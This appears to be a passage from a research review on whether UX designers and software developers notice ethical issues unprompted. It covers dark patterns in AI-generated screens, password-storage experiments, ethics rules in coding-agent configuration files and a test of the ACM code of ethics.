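| Recognized none, but agreed when the interviewer pointed them out | 5 (29%) |
| Recognized none, then agreed about some and not others | 2 (12%) |
| Recognized none, and disagreed with the interviewer | 6 (35%) |

Three of the five who agreed would still have kept the patterns in a real product.

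The 24 percent is a rough estimate because there were so few designers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 47 percent by Wilson's method. The figure also measures prompted noticing, since the designers had just heard what to look for. Nearly all of Boyd's engineers could name an ethical issue when asked, but their question was easier because they could name any issue in a client's project. The designers had to find one particular kind of issue in work they had just declared finished.

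The designers had also received a hint from the consent form, which described the study as being about designers' reasoning on "dark patterns" in AI-powered design and defined these as designs that may influence users' decisions in unintended ways. Ye and colleagues had removed words such as "deceptive" and "unethical" from the definition so that participants would feel less pressure to give a respectable answer. Still, designers who had not seen the form might have recognized even fewer dark patterns. But 13 designers said they did not know the term after agreeing to a form that defined it, so some of them had probably not read it closely.

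Ye and colleagues don't report how many designers noticed dark patterns without being asked about them. The designers did have a chance to raise concerns, such as unease about a preselected box, because the interviewer asked after each task what they thought of the screen and what they had considered while writing the prompt.

### How much depends on the tool and the prompt

The designers in this study used prompts to have an AI tool generate the screens. Many dark patterns appeared without anyone requesting them, and the designers overlooked or accepted them. Three designers were unsure whether their own prompts or the tool had caused the patterns. One suspected that the AI had misinterpreted a prompt asking for something "user friendly".

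To separate these influences, Ye and colleagues collected 127 prompts from 16 of the designers, covering all eight tasks. The designers wrote about three quarters of these after their session, when they already knew about dark patterns. The researchers ran every prompt five times on Figma Make and on two similar tools, Lovable and Vercel's v0. Two of the researchers independently checked the resulting screens.

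| | Figma Make | Lovable | v0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens with a dark pattern (of 635) | 409 (64%) | 420 (66%) | 403 (63%) |
| Prompts that led to one at least once (of 127) | 88 (69%) | 97 (76%) | 95 (75%) |

The differences between the tools could be due to chance. Within each tool, repeated runs of the same prompt gave similar results. In Figma Make, 39 of the 127 prompts never led to a dark pattern, and the other 88 did so in 409 of their 440 runs (93 percent). The outcome therefore depended mostly on the task and on what the designer had written. Figma Make ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, so the rates may differ with newer models.

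The researchers also measured the effect of individual sentences. They left the sentence that stated the task in place, removed one of the others at a time and ran the shortened prompt five times in Figma Make. The effect of a sentence is

Δ = share of runs with a dark pattern without the sentence − share with it

Ye and colleagues tested roughly 200 sentences and found 26 with a positive Δ and four with a negative Δ. A positive Δ suggests that the sentence helps to prevent dark patterns.

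Designers told the tool to avoid a specific dark pattern in only two of the 26 helpful sentences. One of the two was a request for buttons of the same color in a cookie banner. Without it, "Accept" stood out in all five runs. Another five sentences were general requests for ethical or privacy-friendly design. One designer wrote "make it feel secure and respectful" for a page where users request a copy of their data. None of the five screens made with this sentence had a dark pattern, while all five made without it led users through four separate pages to make the request. In most of the remaining sentences, designers described the screen in more detail or asked for something simple and easy to use, so a designer can prevent a dark pattern without having thought about one.

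Five runs are too few to establish most of these effects. Asking for a "clear, minimal" sign-up form reduced the screens with a preselected newsletter from five of five to two of five, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17). The researchers also tested so many sentences that a few would probably seem to work by luck. The all-or-nothing results are more convincing, particularly where the sentence directly describes the feature that changed.

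The four harmful sentences show how designers can request a dark pattern, apparently without meaning to. One designer asked for an unsubscribe page with a confirmation link, and the tool produced a faint unsubscribe link next to a prominent button to stay. Another submitted a long, structured prompt that called for a "Resubscribe" link to appear immediately after users unsubscribed, where they might click it by accident. Ye and colleagues think a general-purpose chatbot wrote this prompt.

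Careful prompts did not always work either. Lovable was asked for buttons of the same color but produced a vivid blue "Accept" next to a white "Decline". According to its log, both buttons were blue, but that was true only in dark mode, and the page opened in light mode. Figma Make made "Decline" invisible on one screen by placing white text on a white background. Nobody intended this, but users would still see only "Accept and Continue". A designer could have caught both errors by looking at the finished screens, without knowing anything about dark patterns.

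### Designers who worked by hand

Ye and colleagues did not compare these screens with ones designers made without AI. Earlier studies show that people also produce dark patterns with pen and paper, but the rates can't be compared directly.

For *Rationalizing Dark Patterns*, Nelissen and Funk (2022) asked 33 people at Eindhoven University of Technology to play junior designers at a fictional agency. Only three were working professionals, and the rest were students, including five doctoral students. Each participant sketched a consent screen for each of three invented start-ups that wanted access to users' personal data. They had seven or eight minutes per screen and a booklet on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

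Of the 99 sketches, 51 contained forced action, mostly because they did not tell users that other companies would receive their data. Eight had a preselected choice. In the discussions, few participants realized at first that their designs broke the law, but nearly all could see it with the help of a checklist. About a fifth judged their screens by what other websites do. One had seen worse consent pages since the GDPR took effect and reasoned, "If they're working, then mine should work too, right?"

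Comparing the 52 percent with forced action to the 82 percent from Ye and colleagues doesn't measure what AI adds, because the tasks were different, most of the Eindhoven participants were students, and a rough sketch has fewer colors and details in which a visual dark pattern could appear.

In *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023) asked 22 professionals in eight small groups to draw an effective way to get website visitors to give their email addresses for a newsletter. Half the groups worked for an imaginary human rights organization and half for a fast-fashion company. Afterwards the groups discussed their designs.

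This study comes closest to observing what designers bring up on their own. Participants rarely mentioned how their designs might affect users or society until the moderator asked, and even then they mostly talked about the intended effect of gaining more subscribers. When the moderator turned to particular groups, participants could name some who might be vulnerable, such as lonely people or young people with little money. The study doesn't give a noticing rate, but the sequence resembles the one in Boyd's interviews.

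The client also influenced what participants saw as a problem. Several groups used moving stories about real people to win subscribers. Designers working for the fashion company acknowledged that this could be manipulative, while those working for the human rights organization did not consider it manipulative as long as the stories were true. One designer said that a "mega massive button" to subscribe would not be a dark pattern on the website of an organization that helps people. Designers who judge patterns this way may be least likely to notice a dark pattern when they approve of the client.

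### What designers report about themselves

Surveys and interviews give a more favorable picture. For *Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues surveyed 34 designers in Finland. They used Gray's five families of dark patterns and a sixth, social engineering, which Gray's group added in 2023. It covers designs that exploit false beliefs, for example by falsely claiming that a product is about to sell out. Thirty-two of the designers (94%) already knew what dark patterns were. Many said that using them would go against their values, and one promised to act as a "gatekeeper".

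They were less consistent about what they had done. Eleven had never used any of the six families, but the other 23 (68 percent) had used at least one. Interface interference and forced action were the most common, used by 44 percent each, followed by obstruction at 41 percent. Only 12 percent had used sneaking, and 12 percent had used social engineering. Of 33 comments that rejected a pattern as contrary to the designer's values, 21 concerned these two rarely used families, and only three concerned interface interference or forced action.

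Designers interviewed in New Zealand by Beattie, Lacey and Caudwell (2024) also had good intentions. They felt that their "moral compasses" guided them but that commercial pressure limited what they could do. The researchers concluded that the designers understood ethics differently from privacy and design scholars and knew too little about how design shapes behavior. In their earlier account, Lacey and Beattie write that some designers had never heard of dark patterns, while others thought they were mistakes, not something a designer or client intended. Privacy was not a clear or conscious step in the designers' projects.

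Chivukula, Watkins and colleagues, in *Dimensions of UX Practice that Shape Ethical Awareness* (2020), interviewed 11 designers, researchers and managers in North America. The interviewers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and instead asked about times when someone else's decision had made the interviewee uncomfortable. Many interviewees felt they already knew enough about ethics to make informed decisions, and a majority thought their managers were responsible for any further education.

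Zhang-Kennedy, Keleher and Valiquette (2024), in *Navigating the Gray*, asked 23 designers about privacy dark patterns that other people had made. The designers tended to be understanding. For example, they often assumed that a colleague had followed the status quo, and considered that reasonable. How they interpreted a colleague's intentions also influenced how they said they would handle a similar request.

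These findings are compatible with the low recognition rate in the study by Ye and colleagues, partly because the studies recruited different people. Silvennoinen and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and most of their participants had more than ten years of experience. The survey was unpaid and took 44 minutes on average, so it probably attracted designers who cared about the subject. In Finland, 94 percent knew the term, compared with 24 percent of the American designers.

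The studies also measured different things. A designer can sincerely reject deception in general and still fail to see it in a cookie banner. The Finnish survey described the patterns in words few people would apply to themselves, such as "deceiving users with false beliefs". To recognize a dark pattern in their own interface, designers have to connect such a description with a colored button or a ticked box that has looked normal to them for years.

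Finally, designers can report only the dark patterns they recognize:

reported use = actual use × share of users who recognize what they did

Of the 34 Finnish designers surveyed, 15 (44 percent) reported having used interface interference. Those 15 could be everyone who had used it or, hypothetically, only the half of 30 users who recognized it. The survey can't distinguish between the two. Silvennoinen and colleagues say it was hard to tell whether participants knew when they were using a dark pattern. One designer had once preselected an option but was "not sure" whether that counted.

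Designers sometimes notice dark patterns at work and act on them. One of the 17 American designers found that the "For You" section of the company's website, supposedly a list of personal recommendations, contained slow-selling products. The marketing team had set it up that way, and the company changed it after the designer reported it. A single case can't show how many similar ones go unreported.

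### Disagreement or blindness?

Six of the American designers saw the feature the interviewer was pointing to but did not consider it a dark pattern. If they had already considered the feature and found it acceptable, it would be unfair to say they had missed an ethical issue.

By the researchers' standard, all 17 designers had a dark pattern to find, and four (24%) found one. If the six who disagreed were right, only 11 designers had one to find, and four (36%) did. The other seven missed something that they accepted as a dark pattern, at least in part, once the interviewer had pointed it out. Disagreement can therefore explain only part of the low rate. This estimate is rough, because some of the seven may have agreed out of politeness, as participants in the Delft study seemed to do, and some of the six may have been defending their own work.

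Some designers recognized the effect and wanted it. One had deliberately hidden "Reject all" in a cookie banner because a shopping website benefits from its customers' data. This designer disagreed with the researchers about which designs are acceptable, but did consider it an abuse to stop people from unsubscribing.

Researchers don't entirely agree on what counts as a dark pattern either. In 2024, Gray's group moved nagging from its own family into forced action. Silvennoinen and colleagues cite a definition by Caragay and colleagues under which a design is deceptive if it violates users' expectations for the provider's benefit. By that standard, a trick users have come to expect might no longer count. The two researchers who checked the AI tools' screens for Ye and colleagues agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 for the sentence tests and 0.93 for the two additional tools, where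 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that trained people can apply the taxonomy consistently, but not that it classifies the right designs as dark patterns.

Five of the designers argued that the brighter "Accept" button helps users tell the buttons apart. One said that users might be tricked into thinking that two buttons of the same color did the same thing. Another pointed out that "we see it everywhere". Ye and colleagues reply that accepting and declining should be equally easy, and that a dominant "Accept" button nudges people toward the choice that suits the company.

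The designers are right that contrast helps users tell the buttons apart, but a bright "Decline" and a pale "Accept" would do that just as well. Designers might not notice the nudge because other websites use it too, but that doesn't make it weaker. Whether a bright button is a dark pattern depends on whose choice it makes easier. On a page that someone has opened to unsubscribe, a bright "Unsubscribe" button is harmless because it helps that person do so.

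Extra steps before account deletion are harder to judge. Three designers wanted to keep features that made users confirm several times, give a reason for leaving or re-enter their password. A fourth favored a large red warning button. They cited the usability principle that an interface should prevent errors. Ye and colleagues classify the extra steps as obstruction because they can frustrate people into giving up.

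Each step in deleting an account should be judged separately. Deletion is permanent, so one confirmation protects users from a mistaken tap. A password protects them from someone else using their unlocked phone. Requiring users to say why they are leaving protects nobody, and a third confirmation adds little to the second. The Finnish designers made similar arguments, and preventing harm was their most common reason for considering obstruction acceptable. One described a health app that made records harder to delete because users kept deleting them by accident. But designers can also use the same steps against users' interests. One of the American designers saw no need to worry about people who delete their accounts, since "they're no longer our users".

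The number of screens with a dark pattern changes with the answers. Ye and colleagues labeled 15 instances of visual interference, which include brighter "Accept" buttons but also other forms of emphasis, and three instances of obstruction in account deletion. Because some screens have several labels, the totals for each type give only a range for how many screens would remain:

| What counts as a dark pattern | Labels | Screens (of 33) |
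|---|---|---|
| Everything that Ye and colleagues labeled | 34 | 27 (82%) |
| All except obstruction in account deletion | 31 | 24–27 (73–82%) |
| All except visual interference | 19 | 12–19 (36–58%) |
| All except both | 16 | 9–16 (27–48%) |

The dispute over the button affects the result far more than the dispute over the deletion steps. Treating every form of visual emphasis as acceptable could cut the share of affected screens by more than half, while allowing every extra step before deletion would remove three screens at most. In the last row, both disputes are settled in the designers' favor, so even a nearly invisible "Decline" and a compulsory exit survey count as acceptable.

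None of the five designers who defended buttons of different colors had heard of dark patterns before the study, but three of the four who defended extra steps or warnings before deletion had. This suggests that unfamiliarity plays a larger part in the dispute over button colors, and considered disagreement a larger part in the dispute over deletion, although the numbers are tiny and each designer had seen only one or two of the tasks.

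The 16 labels in the last row include all six preselected choices, which are harder to defend. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and one of the Finnish designers pointed out that automatically signing people up for a newsletter can be illegal. The two American designers who accepted only some of the interviewer's labels agreed that a preselected choice on a sign-up form was a dark pattern, but rejected that label for a difference in button color. They had not mentioned the preselected choice when the interviewer first asked.

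## Software developers: privacy and security when nobody asks for them

Hardly any developer would defend storing users' passwords as readable text, whereas designers can argue that a bright "Accept" button helps users. Anyone who steals a database of readable passwords can log in to every user's account and, because many people reuse passwords, often to their accounts on other sites. A developer who builds a sign-up form therefore has a clear duty to protect its users, who will never see the code.

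Security is also a practical way to test whether developers notice ethical issues unprompted. Clients often ask only for a feature that works, so a researcher can leave security out of the request without arousing suspicion, then check whether the finished code protects users. The code is still only indirect evidence of noticing, because a developer may protect passwords out of habit without thinking about users, or may worry about users but fail to write code that protects them.

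### The password-storage experiments

Safe storage relies on a hash function, which turns a password into a string that nobody can practically turn back. The website stores

stored value = H(salt + password)

where H is the hash function, the salt is a random value that differs from user to user, and the plus sign means joining the two. When a user logs in, the site repeats the calculation and compares the results. Without a salt, attackers can look up common passwords in tables of hashes that they calculated in advance. Good hash functions for passwords are also deliberately slow, so that an attacker who has stolen the hashes can't test guesses quickly.

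Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to finish the registration page of a social network for their university, and let them use anything they found on the internet. Ten knew the study was about passwords and were told to store them securely. The other ten believed it was about the usability of Java frameworks, and their task description did not mention security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with built-in functions for hashing passwords, and half used JavaServer Faces, which leaves hashing to the developer.

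Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, enlarged the sample to 40 students. They also searched the history of each student's code for attempts at security the student had later deleted. They set a low standard, counting a solution as secure if it used any hash function. Twelve of the 20 instructed students met this standard, and none of the 20 uninstructed students did.

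The students knew that no real passwords were at risk, and 15 of the 28 who had stored passwords insecurely said they would have done better for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers through Freelancer.com to finish the registration page of a network for sharing sports photographs, and told them about the study only after the work was done. They left one freelancer out of the statistics because he had suspected a study.

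| Share who hashed the passwords | No security instruction | Security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Freelancers, first submission | 4 of 21 (19%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |

The uninstructed freelancers did somewhat better than the uninstructed students, but chance could explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are 8 to 40 percent for the freelancers and 0 to 16 percent for the students. The effect of the instruction is statistically significant in both groups and much clearer than the effect of the datasheet in Boyd's experiment.

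Freelancers in the study could turn the job down after seeing the description, which weakens the comparison. At a fee of €100, 11 of 31 accepted when asked for secure storage, compared with 12 of 18 when not asked. The group asked for secure storage may therefore have contained more people who were comfortable with security, which would exaggerate the effect of the instruction.

Naiakshina's (2020) dissertation, *Don't Blame Developers!*, added 36 developers employed by companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either the students or the freelancers. The instruction still made a significant difference, so employing professionals did not remove the need to ask for security.

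An older contest also suggests that professionals overlook password storage. Nine teams of professional developers had 30 hours to build the same web application. Many of their frameworks supported secure password storage, but according to Naiakshina and colleagues, the teams did not use it.

### How much is noticing and how much is skill

A developer has to think of protecting the passwords and then manage to do it, so

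share secure = share who try × share of attempts that succeed

The freelancers' first submissions make it possible to estimate both parts. Some freelancers tried to protect the passwords but used the wrong technique, either Base64, which only rewrites text in another alphabet, or encryption, which anyone with the key can undo. Naiakshina and colleagues rated these solutions insecure, but the freelancers had evidently thought that passwords should not be readable.

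| First submission | No security instruction (21) | Security instruction (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed passwords | 4 | 13 |
| Base64 or reversible encryption | 3 | 5 |
| Readable passwords | 14 | 3 |

Of the 21 freelancers who were not instructed to protect the passwords, 7 (33%) tried, and 4 of those 7 (57%) succeeded. Of the 21 who were instructed to, 18 (86%) tried, and 13 of those 18 (72%) succeeded. The instruction mainly changed whether freelancers tried. If the uninstructed group had tried as often as the instructed group and still succeeded in 57% of attempts, 49% of its solutions would have been secure instead of 19%.

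The 33 percent is a better estimate of unprompted noticing than the 19 percent. It equals the rate among Boyd's engineers without a datasheet, but this is partly a coincidence, because the interval runs from 17 to 55 percent and the tasks were quite different. One more freelancer asked whether to store the passwords securely, then submitted readable ones before anyone replied.

When a freelancer's first submission stored passwords in readable form, the supposed start-up asked for secure storage. Ten of the 14 uninstructed freelancers who received this request then hashed the passwords, so most could meet the low standard once asked. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, while another wanted an extra €20.

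But their solutions were often poor. Seven of the ten used a single round of a fast hash function (MD5 or SHA-256) without a salt. On their first attempt, only 5 of 21 instructed freelancers met the industry standard of at least six points on a seven-point scale for the hash function, its settings and the salt. A reminder can therefore help developers who fail to notice the issue, but it doesn't correct outdated knowledge.

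Interviews with the students also point to noticing as the main obstacle. Nine of the ten uninstructed students in the 2017 study understood hashing at least roughly, and six could explain it in more depth, yet none had used it. One said, "I didn't notice that, I should store password securely." An instructed student could not correctly explain hashing but still stored the passwords to industry standard by using Spring's built-in function.

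In an early trial of that study, some students secured their code after a final questionnaire asked about password storage. They already had the skill but didn't use it until the questions prompted them. Naiakshina and colleagues also asked students to think aloud, as Boyd did, but most said nothing while programming.

Not everyone who left the passwords readable had overlooked them. The 20 uninstructed students in the enlarged study gave these accounts:

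| Account | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not realize that hashing and salting mattered | 8 |
| Put a working page before security | 3 |
| Knew that security was needed, but gave no reason for omitting it | 3 |
| Tried to secure the passwords and gave up | 2 |
| Said that security was not part of the task | 2 |
| Wrongly believed that the passwords were secure | 2 |

Judging by the code history alone, 2 of 20 students (10%) noticed the issue. Counting everyone in the table who might have thought of it and left it out gives 10 of 20 (50%). The true rate is probably between these figures. Naiakshina and colleagues point out that the students may have overstated or understated their awareness. The eight in the first row may also have lacked knowledge, which is different from failing to notice.

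Many freelancers considered security the client's responsibility. One who had stored readable passwords said, "I cannot find it in requirements, password encryption." Even some freelancers whose job description required secure storage said that the client should specify it. One of them made the offer quoted in the freelancer study's title.

Developers' own accounts of their habits are too favorable. Of 30 freelancers who said they store passwords securely even when not asked to, 14 had first submitted an insecure solution. Naiakshina and colleagues also warn against relying on an earlier survey in which half of 228 app developers reported storing data securely, because developers can misunderstand what secure storage is.

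The wording and size of the task also matter. In an experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues, 162 of 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub (53%) stored login details securely. They had three short tasks, all related to security, whereas the students in Bonn had to get a whole registration page to work. Developers who wrote code for storing passwords in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) did worse, with 38% hashing the passwords and 14% adding a salt. Those who had to write a specification first did slightly better, and some recognized threats to their solutions when they had time to reflect.

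### The same task with AI assistants

All these experiments took place before developers routinely used AI assistants. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 21 students in 2023 and with 80 freelancers. Some participants were told to use an AI assistant, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both, and some were given neither instruction. Those not told to use AI could still use it.

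Among the students, the results were:

| Instruction | Students | Working page | Hashed passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Use AI | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Store passwords securely | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The first row is weak evidence that students still overlook security, since none of those five students got the page to store any data. The two students who hashed passwords with only the AI instruction are more informative. One copied the security code from a blog. The other already knew about hashing and salting, looked for current advice, and had Microsoft Copilot write the code.

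Suggestions from an AI assistant did not always help. ChatGPT recommended a suitable hash function to one student in the middle of an answer about other parts of the code. The student adopted every suggestion except that one, and later reported having been unaware of security. The screen recording shows only that the advice was there, so the student may have skimmed past it or decided it was unnecessary.

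In the larger freelancer study, the security instruction significantly improved the solutions, and adding an instruction to use AI did not weaken this effect. Yardim and colleagues conclude that developers with AI assistants still need explicit guidance. Because the participants chose what to ask the assistant and which suggestions to keep, these results don't show what an assistant would leave out by itself.

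### Privacy is harder to score

A readable password is easy to find in the code, but whether a product respects privacy often depends on what it is for. An app for runners needs its users' location to draw their routes, while a flashlight app does not. So a developer must ask whether to collect the data at all, as well as how to protect it.

Developers still run into problems with privacy when they are told to consider it. Senarath and Arachchilage (2018), in *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, studied these problems by giving 36 developers a software design task with instructions to embed privacy. Because of these instructions, the study can't show how often developers notice privacy issues unprompted. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on privacy in software development, reports that developers often lack awareness of privacy, which makes it hard for them to turn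 privacy principles into product requirements, and so they give privacy low priority.

Online forums let researchers see what developers discuss when no researcher has prompted them. *How Developers Talk About Personal Data*, by Li, Louie and colleagues, analyzed 207 threads, with 4,772 posts, that mentioned some form of personal data on a Reddit forum for Android developers. This selection can include a developer who asks how to read a phone's contact list without mentioning privacy, whereas a search for the word "privacy" would find only developers who had already thought of it. Even a careful count of such threads would not show how often developers in general notice privacy issues, since people mostly post when they have a question.

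### What developers write down for coding agents

Many projects now contain configuration files for AI coding agents, which are assistants that can edit files and run commands on their own. Developers use these files to describe the project and set rules for the agent, such as which tests to run and when to ask for permission. Nobody requires developers to mention ethics in them, so the files are another source of evidence on whether they do so unprompted.

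Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub. They looked for statements that matched any of the Australian government's eight principles for AI ethics and found at least one in 39.4 percent of the files and 61.5 percent of the projects.

| Principle | Files | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
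| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Report failures and skipped steps |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and access keys out of shared code |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not weaken tests to make them pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the interface work with screen readers |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let users reject individual suggestions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options and leave the choice to the user |
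| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit how many changes volunteers have to review |

There were too many files to read by hand, so the researchers divided them into 229,816 sections and had two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, classify each one. A file counted as ethics-related if either model flagged any of its sections. Three of the researchers also labeled 1,055 files themselves, using 93 to improve the models' instructions and the other 962 to test the method.

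Weighted to represent the whole collection, the final method had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85 percent of the flagged files really were ethics-related by the researchers' standard. Its recall was 0.89, meaning that it found 89 percent of the files that were. These errors largely cancel out:

corrected share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall = 39.4% × 0.85 ÷ 0.89 = 37.6%

The models were less reliable at telling the principles apart. Precision was 0.93 and recall 0.91 for fairness, but 0.71 and 0.65 for human-centred values. True recall may be lower, because the researchers tested only sections to which at least one model had assigned a principle.

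The definition of an ethics-related statement affects the result far more than these errors do. When the models had only the official definitions of the principles, they flagged about 13 percent of the files. The researchers judged that this missed nearly two thirds of the relevant files, so they added examples of borderline cases to the instructions, and the share rose to about 39 percent. A reader with a narrower idea of ethics might prefer a figure closer to 13 percent.

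Many of the rules are ordinary good engineering. A developer who forbids an agent to weaken tests may be thinking of future users, or may just want software that works. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they classified statements by their content rather than by the developer's motive. Some rules were written after an accident. In one settings file, developers blocked a command because it had "caused work loss multiple times", so they were reacting to damage to their own work rather than foreseeing harm to someone else.

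The researchers read 702 samples from 679 files to see what the statements were about. Developers mentioned themselves, project maintainers or other contributors in 57 percent of the samples, and the software's end users or society in only 20 percent. The most common privacy instructions were about protecting sensitive data, and most of these concerned passwords and access keys that an agent might leak. The 15.1 percent for privacy and security therefore doesn't measure how often developers think about their users' personal data.

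An instruction can also be counted under a principle that it opposes. Fifteen of the sampled files dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, and in six of them developers told the agent to leave the credit out. These developers had considered whether to disclose the use of AI and decided against it, so a count of mentions is weak evidence of which choice people made.

None of the 93 fairness files in the sample contained an instruction about discrimination or bias. Developers wrote instead about translation, accessibility and users with different levels of skill. If the sample is representative of all files that mention fairness, at most about 3 percent of those files contain an instruction about discrimination (the 95 percent upper limit), or roughly 70 of all 40,079 files. The models could have missed some of these instructions or assigned them to a different principle, but they appear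 to be rare.

This omission does not prove that developers failed to notice discrimination. Some projects make no decisions about people, and developers of hiring tools and other software that does may check for bias in a separate test. As with other traces of real work, the total number of issues is unknown, so a noticing rate can't be calculated. Some concerns are also hard to turn into instructions. An agent can follow a rule to translate every label, and a developer can easily check the result, but a rule against discrimination, like a fairness toolkit, is of little use until someone has worked out whom the software might treat unfairly.

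## Whether codes of ethics, reminders and training change what people do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and calls the current one a basis for ethical decision making. Universities and employers also try to influence practitioners with courses, reminders and tools that suggest possible harms. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but few checked whether people then noticed more ethical issues. Most measured what people decided about an issue the researchers had already pointed out, or the quality of the finished work.

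### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 vignettes. About half saw the ACM code before answering.

The researchers had hoped to base the vignettes on developers' own experience. They held two rounds of pilot interviews, each with three software engineering researchers. In the first round they asked for examples of ethical decisions about software. In the second they went through the principles of the code one by one to prompt more examples. They concluded that developers might not be able to recall ethical decisions they had made at work, or might not be comfortable discussing them face to face. People who treated a decision as purely technical would have trouble recalling it as an ethical one,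 but a few informal interviews can't show whether this was the reason or whether people had forgotten or were embarrassed.

McNamara and colleagues based vignettes on posts tagged "ethics" on Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They sorted 82 posts into six topics, such as user data, intellectual property and honesty toward customers. Developers who use this tag have already noticed an ethical issue, so the vignettes probably underrepresent the issues that developers overlook. The researchers added scenarios from an older study of business students, tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and kept 11. They preferred vignettes that the graduate students disagreed on, because a code of ethics can't improve a decision that everyone already gets right.

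Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned each of them one of two descriptions of the company. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The other group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The experiment compared a specific code with a general statement that ethics matters, and had no group that read nothing about ethics. Only 24 of the students and 39 of the professionals said they already knew that the ACM had a code.

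Each vignette in McNamara and colleagues' study offered two actions and the option "unsure". In one, a developer can't meet a deadline during working hours and isn't allowed to take the computer out of the office. The two actions were to copy the data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or to stay late.

The researchers tested each vignette separately with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which puts all the answers in order and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher. Running 11 tests creates a problem. If the code had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 would be

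1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the 11 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k ÷ 11 × 0.05. If only one vignette shows an effect, its p-value has to be 0.0045 or lower to count as statistically significant.

No vignette showed a significant difference, either among students or among professionals. The researchers also tracked the students' use of the web page with the code of ethics. Excluding two students who had neither opened the full text nor spent 30 seconds on the page didn't change the result.

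The correction changed the result for one vignette about intellectual property. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 35 of 49 (71%) chose the first option, compared with 28 of 56 (50%) in the control group. On its own, this difference has a p-value of about 0.02, but with 11 vignettes, chance would produce at least one difference this unusual about 23% of the time. Students chose the first option at nearly the same rate in both groups (45% and 47%).

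### Who would build test-evading software

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's diesel cars contained software that recognized when regulators were inspecting the car and reduced its emissions only then. Participants gave these answers:

| Group | Would build the software | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the code (29) | 5 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
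| Students without the code (34) | 7 (21%) | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals with the code (49) | 21 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals without the code (56) | 21 (38%) | 3 | 32 |

McNamara and colleagues label the two actions only A and B in their results, but their other figures show that A means building the software. They report that 19 students recognized the news story and that none of them would build it. That leaves at most 44 students who could have chosen to build it, too few to account for the 47 who chose B.

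In total, 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) would build the software. All but five of the 105 said that ethical behavior is definitely or probably important for success in an organization, so at least 37 of the 42 who would build it said this. Asking about values therefore can't identify the people who would build it, just as it can't identify the Finnish designers who rejected deception but had used dark patterns.

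Of the 44 students who did not mention the Volkswagen story, 12 (27%) would build the software, compared with none of the 19 who mentioned it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble infamous cases might influence them.

This is a promising idea, but the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story. Students who follow the news may differ from others in many ways, and those who recognized the scandal may have been thinking of its cost to Volkswagen. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, although most were over 40 and the scandal had made headlines around the world, so many participants who knew the story probably didn't bring it up. A student who had just agreed to build such software had a reason not to. A better test would show the story to a random half of the participants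 and then give all of them a vignette about a different kind of deception.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

NC State's press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018) has a more confident title than the data support. The smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

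where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and p is the share of people who choose a given answer. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For the professionals, with p = 0.5,

Δ = 2.80 × √(0.25 × (1/49 + 1/56)) = 0.27

So the study could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points among professionals and 35 among students. Under the corrected threshold for a single vignette, those figures rise to 36 and 47 points. Few people would expect a page of principles to have such a large effect. For the effect to be reliably detected on the Volkswagen vignette, even without the correction, the code would have had to cut the share of professionals willing to build the software from 38 percent to about 14 percent.

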